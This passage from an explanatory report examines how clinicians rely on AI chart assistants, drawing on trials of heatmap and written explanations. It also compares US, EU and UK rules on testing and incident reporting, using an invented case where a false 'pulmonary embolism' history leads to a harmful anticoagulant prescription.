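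Relying on the citations was generally sensible. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most of the physicians saw support in a citation, and on 65.8% of the other questions. Physicians who started with a wrong answer adopted CORA's correct one 77% of the time when a citation seemed to support it, and 34% of the time otherwise.

The physicians' own ratings defined these groups, so the study cannot show that the citations changed their minds. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. The percentages are also uncertain because the groups contain only 23 and 25 decisions, though the difference between them is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

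The 23 decisions with apparent support are more relevant to a chart assistant misled by a false entry, because the entry it cites really will support its answer.

### Two trials of explanations

Explanations are meant to help clinicians catch errors they would miss if they saw only the answer. They also matter legally, because US rules for some decision-support software depend partly on whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The results of two randomised experiments seem to conflict on whether explanations work.

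Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They assessed two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. The researchers had made the model systematically biased in three of those six. Half of the participants also saw an explanation, a heatmap over the chest X-ray showing which areas the model had used.

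| Change from 73.0% baseline accuracy | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The model's heatmap highlighted features such as bone density instead of the lungs. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and disregard the prediction. Participants lost accuracy mostly by diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

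The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). This result is consistent with a useful benefit or none, but it rules out anything close to full protection.

In the other experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). One group worked without AI. The other three received GPT-4's diagnoses in different formats, with any mistakes left in. Where the table gives a range, its two ends are the rates for correct and faulty explanations.

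| Format of the advice | Advice correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy (95% interval) | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on list) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

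In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a model's wrong advice about as often with a step-by-step explanation (30%) as with almost no explanation (25% to 31%). When the model listed five diagnoses, they followed the first most of the time, even when it was wrong. The study's conclusion that step-by-step explanations help physicians identify and correct the model's errors is therefore true in comparison with the list, but not in comparison with almost no explanation.

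Most of the 7.2-point advantage over the plain diagnosis must therefore have had another cause. The step-by-step advice was right in one more case out of 20, which could account for up to about five of those points. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step explanations had no significant benefit. They object that this leaves out the cases where support mattered most. A separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured the explanations. Radiologists followed correct advice somewhat more often when it included the reasoning.

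The two experiments hardly conflict when correct and incorrect advice are considered separately. In both, explanations slightly increased the benefit of correct advice and did little to protect against incorrect advice. The headline results look opposite mainly because Jabbour and colleagues reported results for biased predictions separately, whereas Spitzer and colleagues averaged results across all advice, most of which was correct.

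### Why the format may still matter

A heatmap shows which areas of an image influenced a model's output, but not how the model interpreted them. To use one as a warning, a clinician has to realise that highlighted ribs mean the model is estimating age, and then decide to ignore a prediction that may look reasonable. A written explanation names findings that the clinician can compare with the case.

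The participants also differed. Most hospital clinicians read fewer scans than radiologists do, so they may have been less able to interpret the heatmaps. But expertise is probably not the whole explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction, and only to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction.

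Written explanations helped people reject wrong advice in an experiment outside medicine. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants who saw only the AI's answer recovered from its errors 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for those who also saw an explanation written by a language model. The group that saw explanations also agreed with the AI's correct answers more often (89.2% against 62.5%).

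An LSAT question contains everything needed to check the reasoning, so a careful reader can find the faulty step. The radiologists had to judge a scan for themselves, and a written account of the scan could contain errors that checking its logic would not reveal. Some chart questions are like the LSAT questions, and others are like the scans. If the tool writes "the patient has had a pulmonary embolism, so a new clot is likely", the logic is sound, and the clinician can find the error only by learning that the patient never had one.

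### Errors in the advice and errors in the chart

In all of these trials, the error was in the AI's advice and the description of the patient was accurate. The researchers altered ChatGPT's suggestions, biased a model or used the models' own mistakes. A physician who doubted the advice could return to the case and find evidence against it. But when a false chart entry has misled the tool, the same check may lead the physician to the same false entry.

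A doctor can read the tool's answer, open the cited note, find "history of pulmonary embolism" and still end up with the wrong history. Automation bias is therefore a poor name for the problem, because the doctor did check the output.

The trials could therefore underestimate how often clinicians would go along with this kind of error. They could also overestimate it, because a doctor on a ward can ask the patient, unlike someone reading a written case. Linzmayer and Elhadad propose testing false statements inside retrieved notes, but on models rather than clinicians. A trial with clinicians would need charts with and without a false entry, and physicians working both with and without the assistant. The physicians working without it would show how many errors the chart causes by itself.

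Such a trial should also record which notes the physicians open. For the man whose "PE" had once meant "physical examination", any recent note would have seemed to confirm the false history, and only the earliest mention showed what the letters meant. A chart assistant that links to the latest mention of a diagnosis makes such a mistake harder to trace than one that links to the first.

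## Rules for clinical decision-support software in the United States and Europe

The man whose "PE" once stood for "physical examination" makes a good test case for the law. Suppose his hospital's chart assistant finds "history of pulmonary embolism" in last year's notes and suggests an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots. His doctor opens the linked note, sees the same history and prescribes the drug. Nobody asks the man about it, and he has a serious bleed. (The suggestion, the prescription and the bleed are invented.)

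Whether the assistant is legally a medical device mainly determines who should have tested it for this error, who should have known of the risk and who must report the bleed. US law exempts much decision-support software, provided that clinicians can check its reasoning. EU law exempts very little, but its most relevant duties for medical devices do not start until 2028.

### Four conditions in US law

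In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
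2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support health care professionals, or give them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. Its purpose is to let those professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the software when they decide about an individual patient.

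All four conditions concern what the developer intends. A program can meet the fourth even if most doctors never review anything, provided the developer designed it so that they could. The government can still bring an exempt program back under device law by issuing a formal order with a finding that the program would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the conditions. The FDA's guidance page lists the current version, dated January 29, 2026, as final. Even final guidance is only advice, and "should" in it means that the FDA recommends a step but does not require it.

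A chart assistant that reads only text passes the first condition. It may use a radiologist's report on an X-ray, but it becomes a device if it analyses the X-ray itself. Similarly, software that uses a single blood glucose result is exempt, but software that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a device. In the chest X-ray experiment, earlier reports misled image-reading models. Those models would be devices in clinical use, while a text-only model with the same weakness might not be.

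Under the second condition, the FDA expects general medical sources, such as guidelines and studies, to be independently verified as accurate, reliable and free of material omissions. For patient information, it asks instead that it be of a kind that clinicians use in care. A past diagnosis of pulmonary embolism meets that description even if the patient never had one.

Software that advises patients or their carers fails the third condition and so counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some lower-risk products.

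### What the FDA changed in 2026

The agency published its interpretation of the conditions in 2022, revised it on January 6, 2026, and made a small correction on January 29. Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes them as more than minor and finds it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment first. The commissioner at the time presented the revision as a way to promote AI, but the guidance mentions AI only briefly, as one of the techniques a developer might describe.

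The FDA has changed how it treats software that supports time-critical decisions. In 2022 it held that such software failed the third condition, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. It now deals with urgency mainly under the fourth condition, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review anything. The practical result is much the same, since a program that warns of sepsis or stroke remains a device.

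The other change matters more for the test case. The FDA interprets the third condition to cover software that offers options, such as a list of treatments, but not software that issues a specific directive. It now says it will not enforce device requirements against a program that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program otherwise meets the conditions. Its examples include software that recommends one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

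For some patients with a real history of clots, an anticoagulant may well be the only appropriate option. An assistant that relied on the false history could therefore confidently give a single recommendation and appear to qualify for this leniency because of its mistake. The FDA does not explain whether "clinically appropriate" means appropriate for the actual patient or for the patient described in the chart.

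### How a clinician is supposed to check the recommendation

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients. They should specify what input the software needs, how to obtain it and what quality it must have. They should describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the data and any clinical studies. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and anything uncertain, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

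One of the agency's examples is close to the test case. A program takes a diagnosis of end-stage kidney disease from the record, along with laboratory results and the patient's age and sex, and lists treatments from a practice guideline. It is exempt if, among other things, it names its inputs and the guideline, shows how the patient matches the guideline's criteria and reports any expected input that is missing. An anticoagulant program built this way would display "history of pulmonary embolism", match it to a guideline on preventing further clots and report nothing missing. Its recommendation would still be wrong, even though the doctor could review every step.

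By contrast, one of the FDA's examples of a device is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram but does not disclose which information it took from the record, whether its developers tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the result. The comparison shows that, for the FDA, independent review means the clinician should be able to follow the path from the inputs to the recommendation. The FDA does not ask the software to help establish whether the inputs are true.

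A stricter reading is possible, because the FDA also writes that recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". If the assistant retrieved three recent copies of the false history and left out a scan that contradicted it, its inputs omitted something material. Such omissions are common, and even the best model in the Stanford test of chart questions missed about a fifth of the expected facts. On this reading, many chart assistants would have trouble meeting the fourth condition, but the passage is a recommendation, and the agency gives no threshold for how much a search may miss.

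Language models also make it harder for clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, as the FDA wants them to. The logic is straightforward to explain when a program matches a diagnosis to a guideline. A language model can write an explanation that reads equally well, but Linzmayer and Elhadad found that it may leave out the sentence that changed the answer. It is much easier for a developer to show that its software displays an explanation than to show that the explanation is the real basis for the recommendation.

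The FDA discusses automation bias, which it divides into following incorrect advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. It links the problem to urgency and excludes urgent uses from the exemption. The doctor in the test case, however, had time to open the note and did so. The FDA says that "in some cases" developers "may need" to test whether users can review the recommendations, but it does not specify which cases.

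### If the assistant is a device

If the assistant meets all four conditions, federal device law does not require anyone to test it for false chart entries or to report the bleed. The hospital and the doctor are still subject to malpractice law, and the hospital may have its own incident-reporting system.

If the assistant is a device and the FDA enforces the rules, the manufacturer usually needs the agency's permission to sell it. The manufacturer must also run a quality system that includes risk analysis and design validation. Under Part 803 of the FDA's regulations, it must report a serious injury within 30 calendar days of learning that the product may have contributed to the injury. The hospital has 10 working days to report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or a death to both the manufacturer and the FDA. Reporting is voluntary for individual doctors.

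These duties begin only when someone suspects the software. Bleeding is a well-known side effect of anticoagulants, so the doctor who treats the man may not find it unusual. To connect the bleed with the assistant, someone would have to discover that the clot never happened and then that the assistant had relied on it.

Few generative AI products have been through this process. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) identifies one near-exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to converse with the patient, but a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions.

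In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked on August 18, 2026, for views on how to evaluate such products. It suggested judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Developers would first test the finished product on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical settings. Riskier products would need more evidence.

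Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, lists the ten areas that the FDA proposes to benchmark. Several concern the failings in the experiments on distracting content:

- closing on a diagnosis too early, and whether the list of possible diagnoses is complete
- whether the answer changes with paraphrasing, repeated runs or the order of the inputs
- false confidence about contested or outdated information
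- whether the way the software communicates encourages automation bias

This is the closest the FDA has come to a test for distraction. Changing the order of the inputs would reveal a model that relies too heavily on whatever comes first, but not one that relies on a false history, because the history would be false in any order. A developer could also test "outdated information" with an old guideline, without changing anything in the patient's record.

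The FDA states that its discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper also leaves open which generative AI functions are devices, and that formal policy could take months or years. The comment period closed on October 19 with more than 500 responses, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

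On January 7, 2026, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The January 29 guidance still lists a document of the same title among the agency's existing policies, though it links to the version that international regulators published.

### Labels for AI tools in health records

Developers of electronic health records have had separate duties, which apply whether or not their software is a device. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a federal certification programme for this software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that certification is voluntary, but that hospitals rely on certified products to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes.

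In January 2024, ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which revised the certification standard for "decision support interventions" (ONC, 2024). Among other things, the standard covers tools that learn relationships from training data and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. That definition is broad enough to include a language model that suggests treatments.

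Since January 2025, a developer that supplies such a tool with certified software has had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic, these include who built and funded the tool, its intended use, its known risks and limits, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performs, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users must be able to access a plain-language description from within the software, and that the developer must also describe unsuitable uses. ONC calls the set an "AI model card". Developers must also analyse and manage risks, including those to the tool's validity, reliability, robustness and safety.

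In the anticoagulant case, the card would have described how the developer validated the assistant. It would have covered false chart entries only if the developer had tested for them or listed them as a known risk. The duty to produce a card also generally applies only to tools that the developer of the certified software supplies. A hospital that builds its own assistant, as Stanford and Duke did, does not have to produce a card for it.

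In December 2025, ONC proposed a second rule, HTI-5, to cut the programme back. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven, and one revision would "fully remove" the model cards, according to ONC's summary of *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The rule that ONC finalised on October 26, 2026 removed only 14 criteria, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as a significant retreat from the original plan.

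*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists model cards among the requirements that ONC eliminated despite the retreat, and Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC also eliminated the risk-management duty. The final text of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) was published on October 28 and takes effect 60 days later, on December 27, 2026, except for a few amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027. In early December, the HTI-1 duties therefore still formally apply, but only for a few more weeks.

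ONC hopes the same rule will encourage connections between health records and language models, and it mentions a technical standard for giving these models context. More models may therefore receive more chart text when the federal requirement to describe them ends.

### Device classes in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) has no equivalent of the fourth US condition. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, even if a doctor can check all its reasoning. A program that suggests an anticoagulant for a particular patient is a device, but one that only stores records or runs a simple search is not.

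The EU and the United States differ most clearly on drug alerts. In *Snitem* (2017), decided under the directive that preceded the regulation, the EU's Court of Justice held that a program was a medical device if it checked a planned prescription against the patient's own data for interactions and excessive doses. The FDA lists drug-interaction alerts among its examples of software that can be exempt.

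The regulation has four risk classes: I (lowest), IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11 in Annex VIII, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

Read literally, Rule 11 would put the anticoagulant assistant in class III, because a wrong anticoagulant can kill. MDCG 2019-11, the EU Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on the rule, also considers how strongly the software steers the decision and how serious the patient's condition is. Under this guidance, an assistant that suggests treatments for a doctor to consider would more likely fall in class IIa or IIb.

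For products in class IIa or higher, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product or the manufacturer's quality system before sale. The manufacturer must identify known and foreseeable hazards, including errors by users, and reduce the risks. Copied errors are foreseeable in a product that reads charts, since studies have documented them for years. A manufacturer would find it hard to defend leaving them out of its risk analysis. But the regulation does not name copied errors as a hazard or prescribe a test for them.

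The manufacturer must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if it involves a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health. Incidents include malfunctions, user errors made more likely by the product's design, and inadequate information from the manufacturer. In the test case, the manufacturer might argue that there was no malfunction because the assistant reported the chart correctly. A regulator could reply that the manufacturer should have warned in the instructions that the assistant does not check old diagnoses. Under EU law, member states should encourage doctors to report incidents, but the law itself does not require doctors to report them.

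Article 5(5) lets hospitals that build an assistant for their own use avoid many of these requirements. They must still meet the general safety requirements, review their experience with the software and justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems. A medical device counts as high-risk if it uses AI and needs assessment by a notified body, so most software in class IIa or above that suggests treatments will qualify. Several of the Act's articles are relevant to false chart entries.

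**Data.** Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, "free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. These requirements can conflict, because a representative set of hospital charts contains copied errors. If a developer removes them all, testing cannot show how the assistant handles them. The phrase "for the intended purpose" can be read as allowing developers to keep the errors or add some, but a cautious developer might remove them. The article does not cover the quality of the charts that the assistant reads once a hospital is using it.

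Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Those surroundings include the patient's record, so Article 15 is the binding text that comes closest to covering distracting record content. Developers must also guard against deliberate attacks, such as inputs designed to make the model fail. Article 15 does not set a pass mark or specify which errors to test.

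Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness would not have helped the doctor in the test case much, because her check led her to the same false entry.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the hospital must assign oversight to people with suitable training, monitor the system and tell the developer about risks. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. A hospital controls its own charts, but Article 26 does not mention accuracy, and a false diagnosis in a chart can still be relevant.

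None of these duties applies to the assistant yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to medical devices and other products already under EU safety law. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and emergency patient triage, so a triage tool may have to comply sooner. In general, systems already on the market when the rules begin will be subject to them only if their design later changes significantly.

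The duties could also change before they take effect. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the device regulations to remove medical devices from the part of the AI Act that applies directly and handle AI requirements through device law.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and still regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow the older EU directives. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. In Great Britain, many decision-support programs fall into class I, where manufacturers certify their own products, although the regulator (MHRA) plans to move much of this software into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents on deadlines similar to the EU's, while doctors can report voluntarily through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. The National Health Service in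 England adds two safety standards that suit the test case well. DCB0129 requires the developer of a health IT system to keep a log of hazards and argue in writing that the system is safe, and DCB0160 requires the same of the organisation that deploys it, but neither standard specifies a test. A careful hospital would list "the assistant repeats a wrong diagnosis from an old note" as a hazard and record what it has done about it.

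### The same bleed under each set of rules

| Rules | Who must have tested for the error | Who must be told of the risk | Who must report the bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, exempt software | Nobody | The doctor, through information the FDA recommends | Nobody, under device law |
| US, regulated device | The manufacturer, if its risk analysis covers false entries | The FDA in most cases, and users through the labelling | The manufacturer to the FDA, and the hospital to the manufacturer |
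| US, tool supplied with certified records (until late December 2026) | The developer, under a general duty to manage risk | Users, through the model card | Nobody, under this rule |
| EU, device law | The manufacturer, if its risk analysis covers false entries | The notified body and users | The manufacturer to the national authority |
| EU, AI Act (from August 2028) | The developer, under a general duty of robustness | The hospital and its staff, through the instructions | Mostly as under device law, but the hospital must also tell the developer |
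| Great Britain | The manufacturer, and in the English NHS also the hospital, if the hazard is in their logs | Users, and the hospital through the safety case | The manufacturer to the MHRA |

The third column does not mention the patient. The AI Act gives people a right to know when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only for the separately listed uses, which do not include ordinary treatment advice. Some US states go further. A Texas law in force since September 2025 requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations based on the patient's record. In the test case, such a notice might have led the man to mention that he had never had a clot.

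None of these rules requires developers to test with distracting content, for example by comparing the assistant's answers on a chart with and without a false diagnosis. The general duties could still lead to such a test indirectly. If a notified body or an FDA reviewer asked how the manufacturer had dealt with copied errors, the manufacturer would need an answer, and this paired test would be the obvious way to provide one. The legal texts do not determine whether reviewers ask this in practice.

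### How strict the rules should be

According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it held back useful software by adding conditions that Congress had not written. One of their complaints was about the guidance's preference for lists of options over single recommendations. The trial by Spitzer and colleagues gives this complaint some support, because radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came as a list of five diagnoses.

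Business groups also argue that delay can harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could keep helpful tools from patients and discourage investment, and it asks the FDA to leave exempt software out of the new framework. This argument has some force for chart assistants. Delaying an assistant would leave false entries in the chart, where a doctor may still read them. A doctor without an assistant may also miss an important biopsy because nobody had time to look for it.

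ONC justified dropping the model cards partly by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Hospitals might have used the 31-item descriptions when choosing between products, even though few doctors probably opened them during a shift. The cards had existed for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove them. Low use by doctors is also a poor reason to drop the duty to manage risks, which does not depend on anyone reading the cards. The $1.55 billion in savings that Pennic reports is for the whole rule, so it does not show what the cards cost.

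Speed is a more technical argument for lighter rules before sale. Innolitics argues that a study before launch tests one version of a model, whereas monitoring after launch can catch failures that nobody predicted. The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for such monitoring. This trade works for false chart entries only if the monitoring checks for them, because ordinary quality scores barely changed when Liu and colleagues planted false diagnoses.

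In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026), Vaidya reports that doctors' and hospitals' groups are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The groups have an interest in shifting liability, but they are right about who can do the testing, since a developer can run thousands of altered charts through its model before release, while a doctor sees one answer about one patient. The AMA, the largest US doctors' association, has called for oversight in proportion to risk.

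The US exemption relies mostly on the doctor's review, which is its weakest point when the record contains copied errors. Device law does not require anyone to report injuries involving exempt software, so regulators have no reliable way to learn how often copied errors cause such injuries. This makes it difficult to show whether the exemption is safe.

A narrow testing rule would answer some of the objections about cost. Liu and colleagues needed only 300 admissions to measure how often a model repeated a planted diagnosis. Regulators could require developers to run a similar comparison on their finished product, repeat it when the underlying model changes, and publish the rate. The test would also need to include patients whose old diagnoses are real and still matter. Otherwise a developer could pass by making the assistant ignore the medical history, and a patient who had a clot might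 not get the anticoagulant he needs.
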